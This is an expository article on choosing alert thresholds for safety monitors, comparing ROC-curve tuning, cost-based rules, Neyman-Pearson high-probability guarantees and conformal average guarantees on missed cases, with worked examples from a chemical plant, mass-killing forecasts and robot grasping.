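# Setting a Safety Alert Threshold: ROC Curve Tuning and Guarantees on the False Negative Rate

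## Alert scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

A safety alert system uses a model, sensor or formula to compute an *alert score* for each situation, where a higher score indicates more danger, and raises an alert when the score reaches a *threshold*. Smoke detectors, hospital early-warning systems and monitors on the output of language models can all work this way. The scores of dangerous and harmless situations usually overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms, while raising it misses more dangerous situations. Operators often choose a threshold using a *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*, which plots the errors of every possible threshold on labelled data. They can also use a statistical procedure that keeps the rate of missed cases below a stated limit. The ROC curve is the older method, developed by radar engineers during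 the Second World War and later adopted in psychology, medicine and machine learning.

### A small alert system

In an invented example, a monitor at a chemical plant scores each shift from 0 to 100. Engineers later review ten shifts and establish which ones were heading for a dangerous overpressure.

| Shift | Alert score | Engineers' finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | unsafe |
| B | 88 | unsafe |
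| C | 80 | safe |
| D | 71 | unsafe |
| E | 64 | safe |
| F | 58 | unsafe |
| G | 47 | safe |
| H | 33 | safe |
| I | 20 | safe |
| J | 12 | safe |

With the threshold at 71, the monitor raises an alert on shifts A to D but not on F. The *false negative rate*, or miss rate, is the share of truly unsafe cases that get no alert. Here it is 25%, because the monitor misses one of the four unsafe shifts. The *false positive rate*, or false alarm rate, is the share of truly safe cases that get an alert. Here it is about 17%, because one of the six safe shifts, C, gets an alert. If the engineers lower the threshold to 58, the monitor catches all four unsafe shifts and the miss rate falls to zero, but shift E also triggers an alert and the false alarm rate doubles to about 33%.

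(The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that turn out to be false. At a threshold of 71 that share is one in four, because it counts alerts rather than safe shifts.)

Each threshold gives one pair of error rates, its *operating point*, and the ROC curve connects these points. The horizontal axis is the false alarm rate, and the vertical axis is the detection rate, which is one minus the miss rate. A threshold above 95 produces no alerts, so its point is in the bottom-left corner. As the threshold falls, each unsafe shift it passes moves the curve up by a quarter, and each safe shift moves it right by a sixth. For this monitor, the curve goes up, up, right, up, right, up, and then four steps right to the top-right corner, where every shift triggers an alert. With a perfect score, the curve would go straight up the left edge and then along the top. It would stay near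 the diagonal if the score had no relation to danger.

### Picking a point on the curve

*Youden's J* is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, and the usual advice is to choose the threshold where it is largest. J is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 at a threshold of 58 and 0.75 − 0.17 = 0.58 at 71, so this rule picks 58. Another common rule picks the point nearest the top-left corner, where a perfect alert would be. The distance to the corner is 0.33 at 58 and 0.30 at 71, so this rule picks 71, which misses shift F. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* lists both rules among several in current medical use, along with one that maximises the detection rate times one minus the false alarm rate, which also picks 58 here. None of these formulas takes into account how serious an overpressure is.

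An operator can instead fix the detection rate and accept whatever false alarms follow. The table has only four unsafe shifts, so catching at least 95% of them means catching all four, and the highest threshold that does so is 58. *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables* applies the same reasoning to medicine, where a dangerous or fast-growing disease calls for a high detection rate despite many false positives, but avoiding false positives matters more when the treatment is itself risky. An operator can also cap the false alarm rate and choose the threshold with the highest detection rate under that cap, which Provost and Fawcett describe as the Neyman-Pearson criterion in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. Hospitals may need limits on both rates, since nurses can answer only so many alerts in a shift.

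The remaining rule asks for the least expected cost. Let π be the share of unsafe cases among those the monitor will meet in service, $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss and $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm. Write TPR for the detection rate and FPR for the false alarm rate. The expected cost per case is then

$$\pi\,(1-\text{TPR})\,C_{FN} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}\,C_{FP}.$$

Now compare two points on the curve. A move to the right by ΔFPR adds $(1-\pi)\,C_{FP}\,\Delta\text{FPR}$ in false alarms. A move up by ΔTPR saves $\pi\,C_{FN}\,\Delta\text{TPR}$ in misses. The two amounts cancel when

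$$\frac{\Delta\text{TPR}}{\Delta\text{FPR}} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}.$$

So all points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with this slope, and lines closer to the top-left corner have a lower expected cost. The best threshold is at the point where a line of this slope, moved down from that corner, first touches the curve. Provost and Fawcett work through a case in which safe cases outnumber unsafe ones five to one. If both errors have the same cost, the slope is 5, and a line that steep touches the curve low on the left, where there are few false alarms. If a miss has 25 times the cost of a false alarm, the slope drops to 1/5 and the best point moves up and to the right. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* applies the same rule to scans of liver stiffness, with the harm and benefit of treatment as the two costs.

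Suppose that 2% of the plant's shifts in ordinary service are unsafe, which means 20 unsafe and 980 safe shifts in every 1,000. Four of the ten shifts in the table were unsafe, but the engineers picked those ten for review. The mix does not affect the ROC curve, because each rate is a share of either the unsafe shifts or the safe ones. If the rates in the table held exactly, the losses over 1,000 shifts, counted in false alarms, would be as follows.

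| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total if a miss costs 20 | Total if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 10 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 71 | 5 | 163 | 263 | 663 |
| 58 | 0 | 327 | 327 | 327 |

The formula gives the same answer as the table. The factor (1−π)/π is 49, so the slope is 49/20 = 2.45 if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, and 0.49 if it is as bad as 100. The operating points for thresholds 88, 71 and 58 happen to lie on a straight line of slope 1.5. A steeper line touches the curve at 88, and a flatter one at 58. The best threshold therefore switches from 88 to 58 when a miss is as bad as about 33 false alarms. A threshold of 71 is never the single best choice, although its point is nearest the corner. Provost and Fawcett show more generally that a point can be optimal only if it lies on the upper-left edge of the *convex hull*, the outline a rubber band would take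 if stretched around all the points.

The slope formula also shows how Youden's J weighs misses against false alarms. J gives the two rates equal weight, so it picks the same point as a cost line of slope 1, which treats one miss as equal to (1−π)/π false alarms. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, points out that J therefore treats one missed patient as equal to three false alarms where a quarter of patients have the disease, and one false alarm as equal to three missed patients where three quarters have it. At the plant, where 2% of shifts are unsafe, J treats one miss as equal to 49 false alarms. That ratio may be reasonable for an overpressure, but nobody chose it. Smits accepts that J can suit some screening programmes but objects to using it by default.

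The ROC curve shows both error rates at every threshold and lets people debate openly how to weigh misses against false alarms. *A machine-learning model for reducing misdiagnosis in heparin-induced thrombocytopenia*, a paper on a dangerous reaction to a blood thinner, set its threshold by penalising misses four times as heavily as false alarms, because a missed case is worse than overtreatment. A doctor who thinks misses should count ten times as heavily can find a new point on the same curve without retraining the model.

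The *area under the curve* does not show where to set the threshold, although researchers often use it to compare alert systems. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so it does not depend on the threshold. In the table, 21 of the 24 possible pairs are in the right order, so the area is 0.875. Two monitors with the same area can still have different false alarm rates when they catch every unsafe shift. Suppose a second monitor ranks three unsafe shifts at the top, then three safe ones, then the last unsafe shift, then the rest. Its area is also 0.875. It catches three unsafe shifts before its first false alarm, where the original catches two, but to catch all four it needs a false alarm rate of 50% instead of 33%.

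### The plotted curve is an estimate

The engineers calculated the rates in the table from ten shifts, but the plant cares about future shifts. The curve they plotted is an estimate of the one they would get from an unlimited number of shifts, and the two can differ a good deal. If the true miss rate at a threshold of 58 were 20%, the monitor would still catch all four of four unsafe shifts about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so catching all four is weak evidence that the miss rate is low.

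Estimates of a miss rate improve slowly as the sample grows. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, which designs warnings for drivers and robots, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) point out that catching 30 dangerous situations out of 30 does not prove that a fixed system's miss rate is below 5%. A system with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would catch all 30 about 21% of the time. Luo and colleagues also write that the common practice of tuning a threshold on an ROC curve "provides no performance guarantees". Thresholds chosen for a 5% miss rate on the curve may have a true miss rate above 5% about half the time.

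Choosing the threshold on the same data makes matters worse, because the rule tends to pick a threshold that performed well by chance. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 44,503 people from 100 studies of a depression questionnaire, 4,541 of whom had major depression, and treated the pool as the whole population. In it, Youden's J was largest at a cutoff of 8, which detected 80.4% of cases. They then drew 1,000 random "studies" of 100 people each and found the best cutoff in each one. These cutoffs ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of them were 8. The detection rates measured in the studies averaged 6.4 percentage points above the population's 80.4%. With 1,000 people per study, the cutoffs still ranged from 5 to 11, and the average excess was 1.8 points.

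A shift to lower cutoffs does not explain the small studies' excess detection rate. Lower cutoffs would also have raised the false alarm rate, which on average stayed within a percentage point of the population's. When Levis and colleagues fixed the cutoff at 8 in advance, the excess disappeared. Most of the error was in the detection rate because depressed participants were scarce, with only about ten in a sample of 100. Safety data tend to be similarly unbalanced, with many uneventful days and few disasters.

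### Two kinds of guarantee

The alternative to reading a point off the curve starts with a *calibration set*, the labelled cases that developers keep out of training and use only to set the threshold. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the standard procedure of splitting the data at random, fitting the model on one part and reserving the other for calibration. The two parts are kept separate because a model often scores the cases it was trained on more accurately than new ones. For a limit on misses, the relevant sample size is n, the number of unsafe cases in the calibration set. Data from another thousand shifts without an unsafe case would help the engineers estimate the false alarm rate but not the miss rate.

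Calibration also needs an assumption that links old cases to new ones, usually that they are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Luo and colleagues stress that this is weaker than assuming independent draws from one distribution. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. If the plant replaces its pressure sensor after calibration, later shifts may no longer be exchangeable with the earlier ones, in which case the guarantee would no longer hold.

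The operator then chooses a *target miss rate* ε, the highest miss rate they will accept. The guarantee they get on the actual miss rate depends on the procedure used to set the threshold.

A *high-probability guarantee* applies to the one threshold the operator ends up with. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, that threshold's true miss rate is at most ε. The operator chooses both ε and δ, the tolerated chance that the miss rate exceeds ε. With a miss as the error to control and ε as its limit, the condition in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) is P(miss rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1−δ. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives a way to choose such a threshold for the scores of many kinds of classifier. Statisticians also call this a "probably approximately correct"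 (PAC) guarantee. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) explains that "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

An *average guarantee* limits the miss rate averaged over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The miss rate from one particular set may be higher, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that an average guarantee alone does not ensure that this rate will be close to the target.

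At the same target miss rate ε, neither an average guarantee nor a high-probability guarantee implies the other. With a hundred plants, each with its own calibration set and a target of 5%, an average guarantee allows half the plants to have a true miss rate of 2% and half a rate of 8%. Under a high-probability guarantee with δ at 10%, about 90 plants or more should have a true rate of 5% or less, but the guarantee puts no limit on the others. In the worst case, ten plants miss everything and the other 90 have a rate of 5%, which makes the average 14.5%.

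Both procedures output a threshold, which corresponds to a point on the same ROC curve the engineers could have read by eye. Luo and colleagues say that when the score comes from an ordinary classifier, their method tunes the threshold just as ROC tuning does and adds a guarantee on misses. (In their paper, low scores rather than high ones mean danger, but the same reasoning applies.) The method cannot reduce the overlap between the scores of safe and unsafe cases. That overlap determines the lowest false alarm rate possible at a given miss rate, however much calibration data an operator collects. A threshold below every possible score misses nothing and so meets any target, but it also raises an alert on every safe shift. A plant that wants fewer misses without more false alarms needs a better score, which a second pressure sensor might provide.

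## Forecasting mass killings: a high-probability limit on missed cases

The Early Warning Project at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum ranks countries by their risk of a new mass killing, so that governments and aid groups can act early. Missing a country where a killing is about to start is far worse than warning about one that stays peaceful. Xin Tong, Yang Feng and Jingyi Jessica Li used the project's data to demonstrate a procedure that limits the miss rate with high probability. Their paper, *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, begins with a simulation of what happens without the procedure.

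### Thresholds chosen by observed error

In Tong, Feng and Li's simulation, safe and unsafe scores follow normal distributions with the same spread and means two standard deviations apart. The target miss rate is 5%. (The paper calls the error to be limited, here the miss rate, "type I error" and the false alarm rate "type II error". It gives unsafe cases the lower scores, which is reversed here.) They drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, about half of them unsafe. In each set, they chose the threshold with the fewest false alarms among those that missed at most 5% of the unsafe cases. Because they knew the distributions, they could calculate the true miss rate of every threshold. Only about half of the chosen thresholds had a true miss rate of 5% or less.

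Cross-validation did no better. When the researchers split the unsafe cases into five parts and averaged the miss rates across them, about half of the thresholds again broke the limit. By chance, roughly half of all samples contain a smaller share of low-scoring unsafe cases than the population does, so a threshold that misses 5% of such a sample is too high. Overfitting cannot explain the result, because the simulation involved no training and the score was the simulated measurement itself. Fresh test data helped, but about 30% of the thresholds still broke the limit when the researchers plotted each ROC curve on a second data set and took the point at 5%, or the next stricter one.

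The results get worse when a model is fitted to the same cases used to set its threshold. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, simulated cancer tests that combine several blood markers, and fitted both the markers' weights and the threshold to the same people. Each threshold missed 5% of the cancers in its own sample. With 100 patients, 100 healthy people and three markers, the true miss rate averaged about 8%. Adding three uninformative markers raised it to 10–11%, and with 500 people in each group it was still 6–7%. Weights fitted to a sample, like a threshold chosen on it, perform well there partly by chance.

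More flexible models can break the limit much more often. In *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to recognise molecules with properties such as causing mutations. They found that networks without a calibrated threshold could exceed the intended limit in 70% to 90% of repeated runs.

The same optimistic bias affects published accuracy figures for medical tests, as it did in the depression data of Levis and colleagues. In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated studies that chose their cutoff by Youden's J. A test that truly misses 16% of patients appeared to miss about 10% in studies of 40 people and 14% in studies of 200.

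### The umbrella algorithm

Tong, Feng and Li call their procedure an *umbrella algorithm* because it works with any model that produces a score. It has three steps:

1. Split the unsafe cases at random into two halves, and train the model on one half together with all the safe cases.
2. Score the n unsafe cases in the other half and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Use the k-th lowest of these scores as the threshold, where the rank k depends only on n, the target miss rate ε and the tolerated chance of failure δ.

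A higher rank means a higher threshold, so the task is to find the highest rank that is still safe enough.

The proof needs little more than counting. Let q be the score below which a share ε of all unsafe cases fall, including future ones. A threshold at or below q misses at most a share ε, so the limit breaks only if the k-th lowest calibration score lies above q. That happens when fewer than k of the n scores fall below q. Each score falls below q with probability ε, independently of the others, so their number follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Hence

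$$P(\text{miss rate} > \varepsilon) = P(\text{Binomial}(n,\varepsilon) \le k-1) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j}\varepsilon^{j}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-j}.$$

Tied scores between cases can only lower the probability. The operator chooses the largest k for which this probability is at most δ.

The formula does not depend on the shape of the score distributions or the quality of the model. Even a score unrelated to danger would satisfy the guarantee, but nearly every safe case would then trigger an alert. Training on more cases can improve the score and so reduce false alarms, but it does not change the guarantee.

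### How many unsafe cases it takes

The strictest threshold available is the lowest calibration score, k = 1. It breaks the limit only if all n scores lie above q, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Setting this to at most δ gives the minimum sample:

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

| Target miss rate ε | δ = 10% | δ = 5% | δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
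| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The paper correctly gives 59 cases when ε and δ are both 5%, but its text swaps the values 29 and 45. Making ε ten times smaller requires about ten times as many cases, whereas reducing δ from 10% to 1% only doubles the number. At δ = 5%, the minimum is about 3/ε.

The chemical plant in the earlier example had four unsafe shifts. Even if the engineers had kept all four for calibration, a threshold at the lowest of their scores would guarantee only a miss rate of at most 53%, with 95% probability. The plant would need 59 unsafe shifts for a 5% limit, and 118 if half of them went into training. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package that applies the umbrella algorithm to ordered categories such as grades of severity, has the same minimum sample size for each category whose errors it limits.

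Dangerous cases are often too rare to meet the minimum sample size for this guarantee. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, give the example of a lung cancer data set with 181 patients, 31 of whom have the rarer type, mesothelioma. A 5% limit on missed mesotheliomas at δ = 5% would require almost twice as many mesothelioma patients as the data set contains. Tong, Xia and colleagues propose assuming that the measurements in both groups follow normal distributions with the same variances and correlations, and calculating the threshold from the fitted distributions. This removes the minimum sample size requirement.

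If the assumption is false, the guarantee can fail badly. Huang tested a related method designed to have a 90% probability of detecting at least 90% of cancers. Where the assumption was true, the method reached that detection rate in 77% to 82% of simulations, short of the intended 90%. In a scenario where patients' markers varied and correlated differently from those of healthy people, it did so in 52% of simulations with 100 people in each group and only 17% with 500. More data made the result worse because the method's margin for sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, while the error from the false assumption stays the same size.

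Huang's own method avoids both the normality assumption and the held-out half. It fits the weights and the threshold on all the data, then corrects the threshold for optimism. To estimate the correction, it repeatedly splits the data into halves, fits the weights on one half, and compares the thresholds those weights give on the two halves. The corrected thresholds reached the 90% detection rate in 83% to 93% of simulations. This is close to the 90% target, but the theory applies as samples grow large and gives no exact limit for a given n.

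The saving in data can matter a lot. Huang analyses a breast cancer data set with 64 patients and 52 healthy women. The umbrella algorithm would have to set aside 59 of the patients for a 5% limit at δ = 5%, leaving five to train the model. Huang's method used all 64 to target an average miss rate of 5%, with an estimated 62% of healthy women getting a false alarm.

### The price in false alarms

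Suppose an operator has 100 held-out unsafe cases and sets both ε and δ to 5%. On the observed ROC curve, a 5% miss rate means missing five of the 100, so the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. By the binomial formula, the true miss rate at that threshold has a 62% chance of exceeding 5%. That chance is 44% at the fifth-lowest score and 12% at the third-lowest. At the second-lowest it is 3.7%, which is below δ, so the umbrella algorithm chooses k = 2.

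The simulation's distributions, with safe scores centred on 0 and unsafe scores on 2, can be used to calculate how much this limit raises the false alarm rate. When the threshold is the k-th lowest of n unsafe scores, the miss rate averages k/(n+1), which is also the basis of the average guarantee for robot grasping. Lowering k from 6 to 2 reduces the average miss rate from 5.9% to 2.0%, but raises the false alarm rate on the true ROC curve from about 33% to about 52%. The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes.

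| Held-out unsafe cases | Rank read off the curve | Chance of exceeding 5% | False alarms | Rank with the guarantee | Chance of exceeding 5% | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 3 | 43% | 36% | 1 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 100 | 6 | 62% | 33% | 2 | 3.7% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 51 | 54% | 36% | 39 | 4.3% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 501 | 51% | 36% | 464 | 4.6% | 37% |

An operator who knew both distributions exactly could set the miss rate at 5% and would have a false alarm rate of 36%. With 100 unsafe cases, the guarantee raises the false alarm rate about 16 percentage points above that. The increase is about five points with 1,000 cases and about one with 10,000. For someone who reads the threshold off the curve, the chance of breaking the limit stays near one half even with more data, although the typical excess over 5% becomes small.

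The choice of δ also affects the false alarm rate. An operator with 100 cases who tolerates a 12% chance of failure can set the threshold at the third-lowest score, which lowers that rate from about 52% to 45%.

Tong, Feng and Li tested the algorithm with six kinds of trained classifier on 2,000 simulated data sets, again with about 500 unsafe cases each and with ε and δ both set to 5%. Depending on the classifier, 2.0% to 3.6% of the thresholds broke the limit. The true miss rate averaged 2.8%. This matches the formula, which gives rank 7 for 250 held-out cases and therefore an expected miss rate of 7/251, or 2.8%.

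A single random split leaves half of the unsafe cases out of training and makes the result depend on which half is left out. The researchers therefore also split the data up to 15 times, trained a classifier on each split and took a majority vote. Fewer than 1% of these combined classifiers exceeded the limit on missed cases, and their false alarm rates varied less from one data set to the next. The proof covers only a single split, so the evidence for voting comes from the simulations.

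Their test on real patient data shows how much the increase in false alarms depends on the score. The data contain gene activity in 498 samples of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, 176 of them from high-risk patients. The researchers set ε and δ to 10%, repeatedly split off a quarter of the samples for testing, and compared the umbrella algorithm with thresholds that missed 10% of the high-risk samples in the training data.

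| Model | Misses, training-data threshold | False alarms, training-data threshold | Misses, umbrella | False alarms, umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised logistic regression | 20.5% | 1.3% | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Random forest | 53.2% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 12.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 10.9% | 18.3% | 1.9% | 76.3% |

A random forest combines many decision trees and can fit its training data almost perfectly, so its errors on that data give almost no information about new patients. This is why a threshold meant to miss 10% of high-risk patients missed more than half. With the umbrella algorithm, the observed miss rate exceeded 10% in 7%, 11% and 4% of the splits for the three models. The 11% does not contradict the guarantee, because each test set held only about 44 high-risk samples and the observed miss rate varies around the true rate. All three models met nearly the same standard on misses, but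 naive Bayes, a simpler model that treats the genes as unrelated, gave false alarms for three quarters of the lower-risk patients.

When the false alarm rate is unacceptable, the system can instead leave some cases undecided. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) uses two thresholds and leaves the cases between them undecided. Its procedure limits both error rates with high probability, but counts only the cases that receive a decision. For two normal distributions two standard deviations apart, as in the example above, it kept both rates below 10% and left 42% of cases undecided. A rule based on perfect knowledge of the distributions would have left 19% undecided. On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending in Florida, limits of 25% left 64% of people undecided, and limits of 20% left 96%. In a safety system, someone has to examine the undecided cases, because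 unsafe cases among them do not count towards the miss rate.

### Sixty onsets of mass killing

Tong, Feng and Li used Early Warning Project data containing 6,365 observations from about 50 years. Each describes a country in one year and records whether a state-led mass killing began the next year. The project's definition at the time, which Giving Compass reproduces, covered cases where state agents or groups acting for them deliberately killed at least 1,000 noncombatants within a year, in a country of at least 500,000 people. The model has 32 predictors, including infant mortality, recent coup attempts and whether the ruling elite holds an exclusionary ideology. Only 60 observations preceded an onset, so a model that never raised an alert would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Training for overall accuracy is therefore no use here.

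Setting aside half of the onsets leaves n = 30 for the threshold. At δ = 10%, the lowest limit that any threshold can guarantee is

$$1 - 0.1^{1/30} \approx 7.4\%.$$

This applies to the lowest of the 30 scores. The next three lowest scores give guaranteed limits of about 12.4%, 16.8% and 20.9%. A 5% limit would require 45 held-out onsets, and a better model cannot make up for having only 30.

Tong, Feng and Li devised the *NP-ROC band* (NP for Neyman-Pearson) to choose among the possible limits. They also hold out half of the safe cases. For each rank, the formula gives the lowest limit on the miss rate that the threshold can guarantee with probability 1−δ, which is plotted on the horizontal axis. The held-out safe cases give upper and lower bounds on the share of safe cases without an alert (one minus the false alarm rate), and a vertical line connects these bounds. Joining the ends of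 the lines produces the band. Unlike an ordinary ROC curve, the band shows the range in which the false alarm rate probably lies for each guaranteed limit on misses.

Of the three models the researchers tried, a random forest had the best band over a wide range of limits. Its band suggested that political scientists who would accept a false alarm rate of up to 40% could reasonably limit misses to 20%, with 90% probability. The researchers based the 20% limit on this assumed tolerance for false alarms, not on the harm of overlooking a mass killing.

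The point nearest the top-left corner of the cross-validated ROC curve also had a miss rate of about 20%, but its threshold is different from the one that guarantees a 20% limit. An observed miss rate of 20% means missing 12 of the 60 onsets, or six in every 30. To guarantee a limit of 20% with 30 held-out onsets, the threshold may miss only two of them.

If both error rates were exactly at these limits, the model would have predicted 48 of the 60 onsets and raised about 2,500 false alarms over the whole period, or roughly 50 countries a year. About one alert in 54 would have preceded a mass killing. Analysts could use such an alert to decide which countries to examine, but it could hardly justify an intervention on its own.

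The band's probabilities apply to each limit separately. An analyst who looks at the whole band and then picks the most attractive point is again using the data to choose. The same problem arises with filters for language models, where developers certify one of many candidates.

A more serious doubt is whether the held-out onsets and all future ones are independent draws from one distribution, as the proof assumes. Tong, Feng and Li name this assumption as a limitation of the algorithm. The same country appears in the data year after year, and a regional war can raise the risk in several countries at once. Thirty related onsets contain less information than 30 independent ones, so the true chance of exceeding the limit may be well above 10%. A random split also mixes decades, so it cannot show whether a threshold based on Cold War killings would catch those of the 2020s. A stricter test would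 be to set the threshold using earlier onsets and count the misses among later ones, but at little more than one onset a year, a decade would supply only about 12 cases.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) relaxes some of the assumptions. It combines data from an older population with data from the one where the classifier will be used, and derives error bounds for cases where both the safe and the unsafe distributions have changed. The method still needs data from the new population, so forecasters of mass killings would have to wait until more had occurred.

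Wrong labels are another problem, since death tolls near 1,000 are hard to establish. A peaceful year wrongly labeled as an onset probably has a low score, so including it in the calibration set lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms without endangering the guarantee. Leaving out real onsets is more dangerous if the omitted ones tend to have low scores, because the threshold is then too high. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) addresses unreliable labels by weighting each case by the estimated probability that it belongs to the class.

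The Early Warning Project uses a list of fixed length, treating the top 30 countries in its *Ranking of All Countries* as high risk. According to the project's *Methodology*, its model now has 38 variables, and its *Statistical Risk Assessment 2025–26* also covers killings by non-state groups. The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities* reports that the December 2025 edition assessed 168 countries and placed India fourth, with an estimated 7.5% chance of a new mass killing before the end of 2026.

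A list of 30 countries fixes the number of alerts but does not limit the miss rate. If 40 countries are in serious danger in a given year, at least ten get no alert, however high their scores. This may suit the Early Warning Project's purpose, since *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* presents the results as a starting point for discussion, and analysts can study only so many countries closely. The list covers 18% of the 168 countries. That is less than half the false alarm rate that Tong, Feng and Li paired with a 20% limit on misses, although the model and the definition of mass killing have both changed since then.

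## Robot grasping: a limit on missed failures that holds on average

A warehouse robot that drops a package can damage goods or stop the line, so its operators want an alert before a grasp fails. Calibrating the alert requires recorded failures, which take time to collect and sometimes damage goods. The binomial rule that Tong, Feng and Li applied to mass killings requires at least 59 failures to set a 5% limit on missed failures at δ = 5%. Luo and colleagues instead tune the ROC threshold so that the limit holds on average, which requires about 20.

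The Grasp Quality Convolutional Neural Network uses a 3D scan of an object and a proposed grip to estimate the probability that the robot will pick the object up and carry it. One minus that probability can serve as the alert score. An unsafe case is a grasp that fails, and a false alarm is an alert before a grasp that would have succeeded.

### The conformal rule and its proof

Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing *conformal prediction* in the late 1990s. It turns a model's scores into statements with a known error rate, using only how a new score ranks among old ones. For an alert, the rule has four steps:

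1. Collect n failed grasps that the network did not see in training, and compute their alert scores.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply the target miss rate ε by n + 1 and round down, which gives the rank k = ⌊ε(n+1)⌋.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold. If k is zero, raise an alert on every grasp.

With 19 failures and a target of 5%, k is 1 and the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. A new failure brings the number of scores to 20. If the failures are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The system misses the new failure only if its score is the lowest, which has a probability of 1 in 20.

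The general proof is the same. The system misses a new failure only if its score is below the k-th lowest calibration score, which means that it takes one of the k lowest positions out of n + 1. So

$$P(\text{miss}) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lfloor \varepsilon(n+1)\rfloor}{n+1} \le \varepsilon.$$

Tied scores can only lower this probability, because a score equal to the threshold triggers an alert. As with the binomial rule, the limit holds regardless of the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the network. The proof also does not require independence, which the binomial rule does.

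*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general method, in which the "+1" comes from counting the new case as a miss in advance. A threshold at rank k misses k − 1 of the n calibration failures. Adding the assumed miss gives k out of n + 1, and this share must not exceed ε. The method also covers partial misses, such as the share of a growth's pixels that a program overlooks in an image of the gut. In a test on such images, with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target, the average share missed over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%.

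The conformal rule gives almost the same threshold as the ROC curve. Reading the curve at a 5% miss rate allows ⌊εn⌋ misses among the n calibration failures, so the threshold is the score at rank ⌊εn⌋ + 1. The conformal rank is the same or one lower. With 59 failures, both methods use the third-lowest score. With 100, the curve gives the sixth-lowest and the conformal rule the fifth-lowest. With fewer than 19 failures, however, the conformal rule raises an alert on everything, while the curve still gives a threshold for a 5% target.

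Proposition 1 in the paper by Luo and colleagues gives a slightly weaker guarantee, a miss rate of at most ε + 1/(n+1). The extra term arises because their algorithm rounds up instead of down, so a new failure goes unnoticed in ⌈ε(n+1)⌉ of the positions. Rounding up can add almost one position, and each position has probability 1/(n+1). With 100 failures and ε at 5%, 5.05 rounds up to 6, so the average miss rate is 6/101, or 5.94%.

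To get back to 5%, Luo and colleagues subtract 1/(n+1) from the target before running the algorithm. The product is then 4.05, which rounds up to 5 and gives the same threshold as the four-step rule. The two versions differ when ε(n+1) is a whole number. With exactly 19 failures, the subtraction leaves a target of zero and the system always raises an alert, so their version needs 20 failures to avoid this.

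### Does the guarantee always hold?

The earlier example of 100 unsafe cases, with normal score distributions two standard deviations apart, now gets a middle row.

| How the threshold is set | Rank | Average miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read off the ROC curve | 6 | 5.94% | 62% | 33% |
| Average guarantee | 5 | 4.95% | 44% | 36% |
| High-probability guarantee, δ = 5% | 2 | 1.98% | 3.7% | 52% |

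The conformal guarantee limits the miss rate averaged over calibration sets, so an individual threshold can still have a miss rate above the limit. If 100 warehouses each calibrated with their own 100 failures, about 44 would end up with a true miss rate above 5%, and no one could tell from the calibration scores which ones. Luo and colleagues count it as an advantage that the conformal guarantee "always holds", whereas a high-probability guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ. The conformal guarantee has no δ because the average already includes the unlucky calibration sets. A high-probability guarantee also always holds in this sense, because under its assumptions the chance of getting a threshold with a miss rate above the limit never exceeds δ.

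When the failures are independent and the scores have no ties, the true miss rate at rank k exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows this for the equivalent detection rate. The mean is k/(n + 1), but an unlucky calibration set can give a threshold with a higher miss rate. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the tail of the distribution determines how often this happens.

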